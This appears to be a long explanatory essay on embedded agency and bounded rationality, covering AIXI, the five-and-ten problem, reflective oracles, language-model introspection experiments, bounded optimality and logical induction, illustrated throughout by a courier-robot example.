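Competition produces contrary agents. In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Fallenstein and colleagues imagine two players who are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and know each other's source code. If the first is going to play heads and the second can predict this, the second plays tails. But if the first can predict that, it plays tails too. They cannot both predict correctly. Fallenstein and colleagues quote the game theorist Ken Binmore, who concluded that a machine cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the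 action of the game".

This is a problem for the usual idea of an unboundedly rational agent, which knows the outcome of each of its actions in every possible state of the world. If the world contains other agents trying to predict this one, unlimited computing power isn't enough to give it that knowledge.

### Ideal agents that stand outside the world

AIXI, the ideal agent that considers every computable world, avoids these paradoxes because none of those worlds includes AIXI itself. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic" and compare them to someone playing a video game. The player affects the game only through the controller and sees it only on the screen, and nothing in the game can change the player's brain. An *embedded* agent is more like a character in the game, made of the same material as everything else there.

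AIXI assumes that it will keep choosing actions in the same way whatever happens. A courier robot that reasoned like this could learn that it earns no rewards after falling into the river, but it could not represent the possibility that the water would damage its planner and change how it chooses.

AIXI is also missing from its own list of worlds, because the list contains only computable worlds and AIXI is not computable. Demski and Garrabrant note that the main guarantees about how well AIXI acts assume that the true world is on the list. Without that assumption, AIXI still predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor, but nobody knows whether it acts well.

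In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a thoroughly embedded alternative, in which the agent is just a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter (*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) think this model includes all the problems of embedded agency but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. Demski and Garrabrant object that it measures an agent's intelligence from the point of view of a designer outside the universe who decides which agent to put in it.

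Wyeth and Hutter studied a simpler repair they call joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI predicts only what it will observe, given its actions. Joint AIXI treats its actions and observations as a single sequence and looks for programs that could have produced all of it.

Wyeth and Hutter found that joint AIXI can fail to learn to predict even a trivial world where each observation repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, it never becomes reliably confident that the next observation will match. However, these sequences have to come from an adversary, and no computer could generate them. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. They also show that joint AIXI does learn to predict any deterministic world of the kind it considers if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

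### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that knows how it works can also reason itself into a bad choice. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and it wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own source code and the rules of its world, and makes decisions by looking for proofs:

- It spends a long time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
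- If it finds such a proof with x larger than y, it takes the 5.
- Otherwise, it takes the 10.

The agent receives whichever amount it takes, so it ought to get $10. But if it searches long enough, it always takes the $5. The reason is a sentence, P: "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."

1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. The agent finds it. Since 5 is larger than 0, the agent takes the 5.
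3. The world pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the 10. In logic, an "if–then" sentence is true whenever its "if" part is false, so "if I take the 10, I get 0" is true as well.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this, because it knows its own source code and can follow steps 1 to 4.
6. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.
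7. So there is a proof of P. The agent finds it and takes the 5.

In symbols, with □ meaning "it is provable that", Löb's theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P

The agent has made no logical error. In formal logic, the statement "if the agent takes the 10, it gets nothing" is true because the agent never takes the 10. But to choose well, the agent needs to know what *would* happen if it took the 10, and the truth of that statement doesn't establish this.

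Conditional probabilities have a related problem. The probability of getting $10, given that the agent takes the 10, is the probability of both happening divided by the probability of taking the 10. If the agent is certain that it won't take the 10, this is 0/0, which is undefined.

One possible fix is for the agent to search for proofs about both options, shortest first, and act on whatever it finds. This works in the simple world above, where it is easy to prove that taking the 10 pays 10. But in a world that pays the same amounts in a more complicated way, that proof may be longer than the misleading one.

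An agent that allows for some uncertainty about its own actions can still misjudge them. Suppose a courier robot is almost certain that it will take the tunnel, and only a fault in its circuits could send it over the bridge. A faulty robot would probably drive into the river, so the courier expects the bridge to be a disaster and keeps to the tunnel. It now has a well-defined estimate for the bridge, but the estimate applies only to crossing with a fault, not to crossing in working order.

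The courier could instead take an unplanned route now and then and learn from the results. This would correct the mistake about the bridge, but experiments can also mislead. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, interviewed by an excellent judge of character. An unpredictable theft might go unpunished because the interviewer could not foresee it, but the interviewer would not hire someone with a settled habit of stealing. The result of a random experiment therefore may not show what would happen if the agent chose the same action deliberately.

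Demski and Garrabrant do not expect intelligent machines to lose money in this way. They use the example to show that nobody has a satisfactory general account of what an agent means by "if I did the other thing". An ordinary courier does not have this problem, because its program computes a travel time for each route without asking which route it will take. More self-knowledge is therefore not always an advantage for an agent that lacks a sound way of evaluating the options it knows it will reject.

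### Oracles that sometimes answer at random

Fallenstein and colleagues found a way for agents to predict one another, and themselves, without contradiction. They start with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions for a program, including questions that no program could answer alone. The oracle takes a machine M and a number p, and the question is always "Is the probability that M outputs 1 greater than p?" M may consult the same oracle. If M always finishes with an output of 0 or 1, then a *reflective* oracle

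- answers yes if the probability is greater than p
- answers no if it is less than p
- may answer at random if it is exactly p.

The last rule resolves the case of the contrary robot. Let an output of 1 mean "bridge". The robot asks the oracle whether it will take the bridge with a probability greater than one half, then takes the tunnel if the answer is yes and the bridge if the answer is no. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would answer yes and the robot would always take the tunnel, so the probability would be 0. If it were below one half, the oracle would answer no and the robot would always take the bridge, so the probability would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly one half. The oracle then chooses its answer by tossing a fair coin, and the robot does take the bridge half the time.

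The agent learns its odds but cannot know in advance how the coin will land. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that there is a reflective oracle that follows these rules for every suitable machine at once.

An agent can use the oracle to choose. It first puts its utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. For the courier, let utility be 1 minus the travel time divided by 40 minutes, so the bridge has an expected utility of 0.6 and the tunnel 0.5. The robot then describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

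(u(bridge) − u(tunnel) + 1) / 2 = (0.6 − 0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.55

The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than one half, and takes the bridge if the answer is yes. This indirect method lets the agent's utility calculation include other agents that are consulting the same oracle about it. Simulating those agents could go on forever, but the oracle always answers.

When several such agents play a game, they end up in a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. In Matching Pennies, for example, each plays heads half the time. The players here are ordinary parts of the world, whereas game theorists usually treat players as separate from the rest of it.

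The method does not solve the five-and-ten problem. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the agent already has a model of what would happen if it took a different action. They show how to calculate with that model but don't explain where it comes from.

No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that at least one such oracle is "limit computable". This means a program could approach the oracle's answers by repeatedly revising its own, though nobody could tell at any moment how close they were.

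### Agents with beliefs about themselves

For its predictions to become accurate, a learning agent should also count the other agents' actual strategies among those it considers possible. Suppose two couriers each keep a list of strategies the other might be following and work out the best response to that list. If the first courier's strategy is missing from the second's list, adding it changes the second's best response, which may then be missing from the first's list. Adding that strategy changes the first's best response again. Game theorists call the task of finding lists that avoid this circle the grain of truth problem.

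Small solutions are easy to find. For example, suppose every strategy on the list for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates until a fixed round or until another player defects, and then defects for good. A player who expects such opponents does best with a strategy from the same list.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to construct a far larger list, which contains every computable strategy and also the best responses to beliefs about the list. It also shows that players who don't know the rules of the game, or even that they have opponents, eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium if they occasionally pick one of their hypotheses at random and act on it for a while.

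The same construction gives consistent beliefs to an agent that is uncertain about its own strategy. Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that Elliot Catt and others proposed in 2023, plans only one step ahead and predicts its later actions.

Suppose the courier can take 3 minutes today to collect a pass that saves 5 minutes if it uses the bridge tomorrow. It could plan tomorrow's trip in full, or it could observe that it takes the bridge on 80% of days, expect to save 0.8 × 5 = 4 minutes, and collect the pass. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people use something like the second method, because we make plans without knowing which strategy we will follow. They prove that a Self-AIXI agent with access to a reflective oracle can have its own strategy on its list. It is still unknown whether such agents always learn to act as well as agents that plan in full.

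*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* goes further by removing the boundary between the agent and its environment. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent, and the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. The predictions come from a new kind of oracle, the reflective universal inductor, which combines the forecasts of all the machines that can consult it and gives simpler machines more weight. This definition is circular because the machines' forecasts can depend on the oracle's, but the paper proves that such an oracle exists.

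An agent of this kind can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose the players in the ten-player public-goods game described earlier are copies of the same program and see the same things. Each can expect the others to do whatever it does, so it compares the 30 tokens it ends up with if everyone gives everything with the 10 it ends up with if no one gives anything, and it gives everything. An agent that considers only what its action *causes* keeps its tokens, because its gift does not cause the others to give.

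Decision theorists disagree about which of these agents is rational. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* favours the first, on the grounds that a choice is part of the universe's history rather than an intervention from outside. If this is right, an agent's beliefs about itself can change which action is rational, even when the pay-offs stay the same.

The same way of thinking can also trap an agent. A courier might believe that taking the bridge would show that it lived in a universe where robots come to harm. It would then always take the tunnel and never discover its mistake. The paper proves that in a deterministic world, for any fixed policy, however bad, there are beliefs that make that policy look best to the agent. Deliberate experiments can free the agent from such beliefs, but a robot that tries every action once may try one that destroys it.

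Embedded versions of AIXI are incomputable, and both kinds of oracle produce consistent predictions only if every agent consults the same one. Wyeth and colleagues find a shared oracle hard to justify for separate people or robots, but reasonable for a single agent predicting itself. In practice, neural networks avoid the regress because they learn to predict from examples instead of simulating agents that simulate them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that such a network always returns a prediction, which may be wrong.

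### What language models can report about themselves

Language models are useful for testing self-representation because one can ask them about themselves and check the answers. But their training data includes a lot of text about AI, so a correct answer may come from that text rather than from access to their own workings.

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than another model could. They trained the first model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical questions, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which suggests it used information that was not in the records. When the researchers changed the first model's behaviour with further training, its predictions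 changed to match. The method worked for simple tasks but not for more complex ones. The model may have computed the answer it would give and then described that answer, in which case it would need no separate representation of itself.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic first published in 2025, tested access to internal states more directly. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters, inside a model, and then added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He told the model that it might contain a "thought" injected in this way and asked whether it noticed one. In control trials, he injected nothing.

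Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, sometimes reported an injected thought and named the right concept. It did this in roughly one trial in five under the best conditions, and some other models did so less often. The model reported the injection before the added pattern could have influenced its words in a revealing way, so it could not have noticed itself writing about an odd subject and inferred that something was wrong. According to the study, however, anything else the model wrote about the experience may have been made up.

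Another possible explanation is that the injection disturbs the model and makes it more likely to answer yes to any question. A detection rate therefore means little without the rate of false alarms. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) uses a prompt stating that half the trials contain an injected thought and instructing the model to start its answer with 1 for no injection or 2 for an injection. A model that always answered 2 would detect every injection but be right only half the time.

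*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against this explanation. The researchers injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with the language model Qwen-32B and asked about them afterwards. Normally the model detected only 0.3% of the injections. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it detected 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. If the document had merely encouraged the model to say yes, false alarms should have risen much more.

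The model's answers also carried information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. This information rose from 0.61 bits to 1.05 bits with the document, about a third of the roughly 3.17 bits that perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give. The model could not have learned anything about the particular concept from a general disturbance.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found clear signs in the model's intermediate layers that it had detected the injection, even when it then denied it. These signs weakened in the final layers, just before the model answered. A low score on such a test may therefore reflect what a model tends to say about itself as well as what it can detect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a second language model to grade the answers. Its examples of failure include the reply that a model has no thoughts or mental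 states and so cannot detect injected ones. A model that has learned to describe itself that way would fail the test even if its intermediate layers had registered the injection.

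## Rationality when thinking has a cost

A courier robot that knows how long its planner takes can allow for the delay, but it still has to decide whether planning is worth the time. Standard decision theory doesn't help with that decision, because it describes an agent that has already finished thinking.

### Knowing everything that follows

Suppose the robot courier has today's tide table and the keeper's rule for raising the bridge in its memory. Together these determine whether the bridge is open, but the robot needs 3 minutes to work out the answer. Until then, it relies on its record of past days, when the bridge was open 80% of the time.

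The laws of probability do not allow this. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first, so a robot that is certain of the table and the rule must already be certain about the bridge. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfectly coherent agent is as sure of the digit as of the sum.

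This is the assumption of logical omniscience, which also caused trouble for Savage's bettor on a digit of π. A logically omniscient agent learns nothing new from computation, so computation has no value to it. Knowing the state of the bridge is worth 4 minutes a trip to the courier, however it finds out.

Even checking one's beliefs for contradictions can take too long. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a calculation by the philosopher Christopher Cherniak for an agent with 140 logically independent beliefs. These beliefs have 2¹⁴⁰ (about 1.4 × 10⁴²) possible combinations of true and false, and a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check them all.

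Some philosophers defend the ideal of unbounded rationality by comparing it to a frictionless model in physics. They start with the simple case and judge real agents by how close they come to it. One objection is that physicists later add friction back, while many philosophers treat their results about ideal agents as final. Coming closer to the ideal can also make an agent perform worse when thinking takes time. For example, a courier that spends all day making its beliefs more coherent has no time left to make deliveries.

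The statistician I. J. Good used the term "dynamic probabilities" for estimates that change through thinking alone. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that such estimates can't be expected to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation too.

### The value of a computation

Good also distinguished two kinds of rationality. Type I is the ordinary maximization of expected utility. Type II maximizes expected utility after taking the cost of deliberation into account. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this into the value of computation, a quantity that a program can estimate before it decides whether to think further:

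value of computation = (expected utility of choosing afterwards) − (expected utility of choosing now) − (cost of the time)

For the courier, a 3-minute calculation has a value of 4 − 3 = 1 minute, and the trip averages 3 + 12 = 15 minutes instead of 16. A 5-minute calculation has a value of −1 minute, and the trip averages 17 minutes. The arithmetic is the same if the robot instead drives to the river to look at the bridge, so "a look" can mean either method.

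A computation that cannot change the choice takes time without any benefit. Suppose a one-minute calculation could move the courier robot's estimate from 0.8 to 0.7 or 0.9, but no further. The robot would take the bridge in either case, so the calculation would waste a minute even though it would improve the estimate.

In much of the theory of artificial intelligence, researchers had settled for a weaker property, which Russell and Subramanian call "calculative rationality". A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it began to deliberate. The courier with the six-minute planner was calculatively rational, even though the bridge it chose had lifted in the meantime. A chess program that finds the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long is also calculatively rational.

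Programmers have found partial remedies. Many chess programs use simple rules to limit how far they look ahead. "Anytime" algorithms, which Doyle also describes, repeat a calculation with more time on each pass, so that a reasonable answer is ready whenever the agent has to stop.

### Deciding how to decide

Estimating the value of a computation is also a computation. Suppose the courier robot takes 1.5 minutes to work out whether a 3-minute look is worthwhile. It correctly decides to look, and the trip averages 1.5 + 3 + 12 = 16.5 minutes. The robot would have done better to take the bridge at once (16 minutes), and better still to look without deliberating first (15 minutes). But finding this out would require a further calculation, which would take more time.

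The economist John Conlisk described this regress in 1996. Let P be the original problem, and let F be the operation of adding to a problem the cost of solving it. F(P) includes the cost of solving P but leaves out the cost of solving F(P). F(F(P)) includes that cost but leaves out its own, and so on. For the courier, P is the choice of route, F(P) includes the choice of whether to look, and F(F(P)) includes the choice of whether to spend 1.5 minutes deciding whether to look. Even if each further level took half as long as the one before, the levels would add up to 3 minutes and the trip would average 18 minutes.

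Barton Lipman, also an economist, offered an answer in 1991. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) describes models of this kind as adding levels, usually uncountably many, until the problems converge to a limit that contains every option at every level. The agent should take the best option in the limit. If that option is to look and then take the faster route, the agent need not deliberate further. Doyle cites Lipman's work as showing that reasoning about reasoning can be reduced, in theory, to reasoning that does not refer to itself.

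The regress therefore doesn't rule out a consistent theory that accounts for the time and effort of thinking. But a courier that can't spare 1.5 minutes for extra thought can't work through an infinite hierarchy. Thorstad objects that the effort of solving each level rises rapidly while the benefits soon shrink, so the limit of the hierarchy has little to do with the problems that bounded agents face. He also cites a discouraging result by Philippe Mongin from 2000, in which a solution exists only if the agent's procedure gives the same action in every state of the world. Always taking the tunnel meets this condition, unlike looking first.

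### Judging programs instead of choices

Russell and Subramanian attribute the difficulty to what the agent maximizes over. They read type II rationality as requiring the best deliberation in each single decision. When the bridge is closed, the robot does best to go straight to the tunnel without deliberating, because it loses no time. But to choose this reliably, it would already need to know that the bridge was closed, so the requirement again assumes logical omniscience, this time in choosing how to deliberate.

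They propose to judge the agent's program instead. A program is bounded-optimal if it does best, on average, among all the programs that the agent's machine can run:

l_opt = arg max[l ∈ L(M)] Σ[E] p(E) · V(l, M, E)

Here M is the machine, L(M) is the set of programs it can run, E is an environment and p(E) is its probability. V(l, M, E) is the utility of what happens when M runs program l in E. The formula needs no separate term for time spent thinking, because a slow program acts late, which lowers V.

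A machine with limited memory can hold only finitely many programs, so a best one always exists. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. A small fraction of them play legal chess, and at least one would score best under tournament rules, even if nobody ever finds it.

If we judge programs, the regress stops for the agent, which runs its program and doesn't have to justify its way of deciding. For the courier, a program that always looks averages 15 minutes, one that always takes the bridge averages 16, and one that works out each time whether to look averages 16.5, because working it out takes 1.5 minutes. If the designer works it out once instead, always looking saves one minute a trip over always taking the bridge, so by the second trip the courier has saved more time than the designer used.

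### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian worked out the best programs for a machine that sorts letters into bins by postcode. The machine can run several programs to read the postcode, and the slower ones are more accurate. The next letter arrives at an unpredictable moment, and the machine must then act on the best answer it has.

Suppose a quick reader takes 2 seconds and is right 60% of the time, while a careful one takes 6 seconds and is right 90% of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and an unread letter scores zero.

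| Program | Letters sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Quick reader only | 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% |
| Careful reader only | 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% |
| Quick reader, then careful reader | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 54% |

In the last program, the careful reader finishes after 8 seconds, and until then the machine can fall back on the quick reader's answer. If the next letter always arrived after exactly 7 seconds, the careful reader alone would be best, getting 90% correct. Russell and Subramanian prove that one reader is always enough if the deadline is fixed and known, or if each second of delay lowers the result's value by the same amount. If the deadline is uncertain, the machine may need to run a sequence of readers, from quick and rough to slow and accurate.

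They also simulated a sorter that could choose among 40 neural networks, assuming that accuracy rises with running time according to a simple formula. At the most productive speed, six letters a minute, the best sequence outperformed the best single network by about 7% on the same hardware. It did particularly well when arrival times varied a lot. These agents are very simple, as the paper acknowledges, and strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve when the designer must search a larger space of programs.

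### A program for any deadline

A slightly faster chip could change which program is strictly the best. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which ignores constant factors in speed, as computer scientists do when they compare algorithms. A program *l* meets this standard if there are constants *k* and n₀ such that

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n > n₀

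Here *n* measures the complexity of the environment, V* is the lowest utility the program gets in any environment of that complexity, and kM is the machine M sped up *k* times. So *l* needs only a faster machine to match the worst-case performance of any other program in complex environments.

With this standard, a designer can build one program for every deadline:

1. The designer writes a good program for each of the fixed deadlines 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, in seconds.
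2. The machine runs these programs in order and keeps the answer of the last one it has finished.
3. When the deadline comes, the machine acts on that answer.

Suppose the deadline comes after 5 seconds. The program written for 8 seconds is at least as good as any program that has only 5. Running the programs in turn up to that one takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds, or 3.75 seconds on a machine four times as fast, so the faster machine has the answer in time. The same reasoning applies to every deadline, so a fourfold increase in speed makes up for not knowing when the deadline will come.

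The program still needs a signal when the deadline arrives or, if delay merely makes the result less valuable, a level of quality at which to stop. Whoever sets that level has to know how quickly the value falls.

### What the designer has to know

The probabilities p(E) in the definition of bounded optimality need a source. If *p* is the probability that the bridge is open, the courier averages 23 − 10p minutes by first taking 3 minutes to look, 40 − 30p by heading for the bridge without looking, and 20 by taking the tunnel without looking. Looking is best if *p* is between 0.3 and 0.85.

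The designer can therefore choose the right program without knowing the exact probability. But a designer who believes that *p* is 0.8 when it is really 0.95 will build a robot that looks every time and averages 13.5 minutes, instead of the 11.5 it could have averaged by taking the bridge. The designer now needs the knowledge that the agent would otherwise have needed, and Sotnik stressed that designers have limits too.

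Designers can learn part of what they need from examples. Russell and Subramanian consider a mail sorter that learns both its reading programs and estimates of their quality through training. If each program is within ε of the best possible, and each estimate is within ε_q of the truth, the sequence built from them falls short of the optimum by at most ε + 2ε_q. The guarantee holds only with high probability, and only if future letters resemble those in the training set. Russell and Subramanian call this kind of assumption too restrictive, partly because an agent that learns may change the situations it meets later.

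The designer also has to decide how long to spend on the design. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, note that bounded optimality moves the decision problem from the agent to its designer, who may then run into the same paradoxes. In practice, unlike the agent, the designer can think before the agent is under a deadline, and one design can serve many trips.

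### Rational deliberation, irrational choices

Suppose that working out from the tide table whether the bridge is open takes 5 minutes. The courier rightly skips the calculation and takes the bridge, but today the table implies that the bridge is closed. Was it rational to take the bridge?

Thorstad calls this the problem of rational irrationality. In his example, a traveller books the first hotel room that costs less than $150, lies within five miles of a conference, has three stars and includes breakfast. This rule is a sensible way to save time, but it can lead her to reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a barely satisfactory one for nearly $150. If someone pointed this out, she would probably change her mind. The economist Frank Knight accepted the paradox in 1921 and wrote that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation is more trouble than it is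 worth.

Simon's solution was to call behaviour procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. The courier's choice of the bridge is then rational because it was rational to skip the calculation. Thorstad objects that this hides real mistakes. He cites a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. There is evidence that they sense the risk of error, and leaving quick reasoning unchecked may be a good general policy, because checking everything would take too much time and effort. But the answer is wrong and the reasoning behind it is poor, and Simon's view would count both as rational if the policy was rational.

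Another solution is to lower the standard, so that an act is rational if it is good enough. Thorstad replies with a case from the philosopher Michael Slote, in which a woman sells her house for a satisfactory price although she could get more without delay or risk. Thorstad finds it hard to see how refusing the extra money could be rational, since the woman could at least give it to charity.

His own solution, level separation, compares actions with other actions and ways of deliberating with other ways of deliberating, each by its own expected utility. The cost of thinking counts only when one judges the thinking. The courier therefore deliberated rationally but acted irrationally, and these verdicts don't conflict because they are about different things.

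Level separation also gives an answer to the regress. An agent faces a decision problem only at the levels where it has options, usually the first few. Each is an ordinary problem with its own solution, which may be to do nothing, so they don't need a single shared solution. The agent doesn't have to calculate at the higher levels either. People often think again because they feel doubt, and a robot could have a fixed rule to recheck its plan when two sensors disagree.

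This removes the contradiction, but it leaves the standard for actions as high as before. If a conclusion that the robot was right not to draw made taking the bridge irrational, no bounded agent can avoid acting irrationally. Level separation also doesn't help a designer choose a program, since the best program for the courier is the same whether or not we call its choices rational.

Whether we judge a choice or the thinking that led to it can affect whom we blame. Thorstad describes a mother who borrows too much because her attention is on feeding her children and keeping the electricity on, and whose family is then evicted. Some people think society owes help to those who become homeless, unless their own irrational choices caused it. They will deny her help if they judge her decision to take the loan, but not if they judge how she divided her attention.

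### Betting on unproved claims

None of this determines how confident the courier should be about the bridge before it finishes the calculation. The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that an agent that breaks them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets on which it loses money whatever happens. This test is too strict for logical facts, because a bookmaker can beat the agent by knowing a theorem the agent doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the test but limit the bookmaker's computing power.

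"Logical Induction" treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. For each sentence of a formal language, the market sells a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a probability of 0.3 is a price of 30 cents. A separate process slowly proves theorems, and the agent revises its prices every day. Traders buy and sell at these prices, using strategies that a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. The agent is a *logical inductor* if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

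Suppose the agent always prices "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents. A trader who sells it one share for each digit receives 30 cents a share and pays out $1 about one time in ten, so the average profit is 20 cents a share and the total grows without limit. A logical inductor can't maintain such prices indefinitely. If no efficient method predicts the digits, its price must approach 10 cents.

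Garrabrant and colleagues prove that several other good properties follow from this one condition:

- The agent's probabilities become logically consistent in the limit.
- It learns patterns among mathematical statements, often long before it could prove the statements themselves.
- It has accurate beliefs about its own present beliefs, without the usual paradoxes of self-reference.
- It trusts its future beliefs more than its present ones.

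"Logical Induction" lists 17 features that writers have wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty and shows that logical inductors have 12 of them. One of the other five is that confidence in a general law should approach certainty as the agent sees more instances. No computable method can combine this with consistency in the limit.

A computer can run a logical inductor. The algorithm combines many traders into one, adds more every day, and searches for prices at which the combined trader makes no trades. Such prices exist for any trader.

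However, Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, its guarantees concern the long run, and it does not select which questions to work on. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. A logical inductor could therefore be badly wrong about today's bridge, and it could not determine whether the courier should spend 3 minutes on the question.

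### Methods that keep their promises

Oesterheld and colleagues apply a similar idea to choices. An agent can't simply use a logical inductor's probabilities to maximize expected utility, because it is difficult to say what would happen if the agent took an option it is going to reject. This is also the difficulty behind the five-and-ten problem. Their theory avoids it by referring only to the rewards the agent actually receives.

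The agent faces an endless series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. In each one, it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also has a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and gives the reward to expect from choosing it, called a promise. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions.

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates are no higher on average than its rewards. In symbols, the average of (estimate − reward) over the first T decisions ends up at or below zero as T grows.
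- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendation, and the sum of (reward − promise) over those tests must fall towards minus infinity.

An agent could meet the first condition by always estimating zero. The second condition prevents this, because a hypothesis with a small positive promised reward would then exceed the agent's estimate, and if following it reliably yielded that reward, no test would ever discredit it.

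An auction algorithm meets both conditions. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, up to the amount in the account. The highest bid determines the agent's choice. The algorithm then subtracts the promised reward from the winner's account and adds the actual reward. It also gives every hypothesis small allowances so that none drops out for good.

In the courier example, the reward is 1 − t/40, where t is the travel time in minutes, and "look, then take the faster route" is a separate option.

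| Recommendation | Promise | Average reward | Average change in account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0.75 | 0.60 | −0.15 |
| Bridge | 0.59 | 0.60 | +0.01 |
| Tunnel | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Look (3 minutes) | 0.62 | 0.625 | +0.005 |

The first hypothesis promises the reward for an open bridge every time, so it soon runs out of money. Of the others, the one that recommends looking has the highest bid. If the robot has no faster way to predict the state of the bridge, it will eventually look on almost every trip, without ever calculating whether a look is worth 3 minutes.

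Oesterheld and colleagues prove this kind of guarantee in general. If one option always gives at least a certain reward, and an efficient method can identify that option, the agent's long-run average reward is at least that high. If no method the agent can run distinguishes an option's rewards from random ones, the agent does at least as well as their average. For example, suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a fixed reward and a reward equal to a remote binary digit of π. It learns to choose the digit if the fixed reward is below one half, and the fixed reward if it is above one half.

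The theory also handles a choice that would make a logically omniscient agent contradict itself. The first option gives a certain reward of 0.5, and the second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent that knew it would take the first option would switch to the second, and one that knew it would take the second would switch to the first. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the first option because it gets nothing whenever it takes the second. Two such agents can also learn to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, although the theory allows many other outcomes.

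These agents need more computing power than the methods they judge. Outside trivial cases, an agent that covers every hypothesis computable within a given time limit can't stay within that limit itself, though it needs to exceed it only slightly. (The limit is a rate of growth, so a processor that is faster by a constant factor makes no difference.)

Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a general method exists for building their agents, whereas bounded-optimal agents are usually hard to design. The designer doesn't have to know which environment the agent will face, but gets no guarantee about any finite number of trips. By definition, the agents aim only at the reward for the present decision, so a courier of this kind wouldn't spend 3 minutes today on a pass that saves it more time tomorrow.

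The paper leaves open whether the theory can help build better real systems. One obstacle is that the agent must keep testing overoptimistic hypotheses forever, though less and less often. A hypothesis that recommends driving across thin ice and predicts a reward of 1 will occasionally win the auction. The theory assumes that another decision always follows, but a real courier might not survive the first test.

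## Choosing what to leave out of a representation

An agent that is short of time can stop calculating early or leave facts out of its representation. If only the state of the bridge matters to the crossing, the courier robot can drop the 30 other yes-or-no facts it tracks and plan over two states instead of 2.1 billion.

Several mathematical theories describe how to choose which details to leave out. Depending on the theory, omitting a detail removes a state to plan over, a number to store, a bit of information to process, or an item for a person to keep in mind. All of them assume that an omission makes the decision easier but reduces its quality, although ignoring information can sometimes improve a choice.

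### Merging states

State abstraction means treating several states of the world as one in order to make planning cheaper. The cost it tries to reduce is the number of states. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought earlier methods into one framework for Markov decision processes. Their criteria for merging two states include agreement on:

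- dynamics and reward, meaning that each action brings the same immediate reward in both states and the same chance of moving into each merged group
- action values, meaning that each action has the same long-run value in both states if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards
- the best action.

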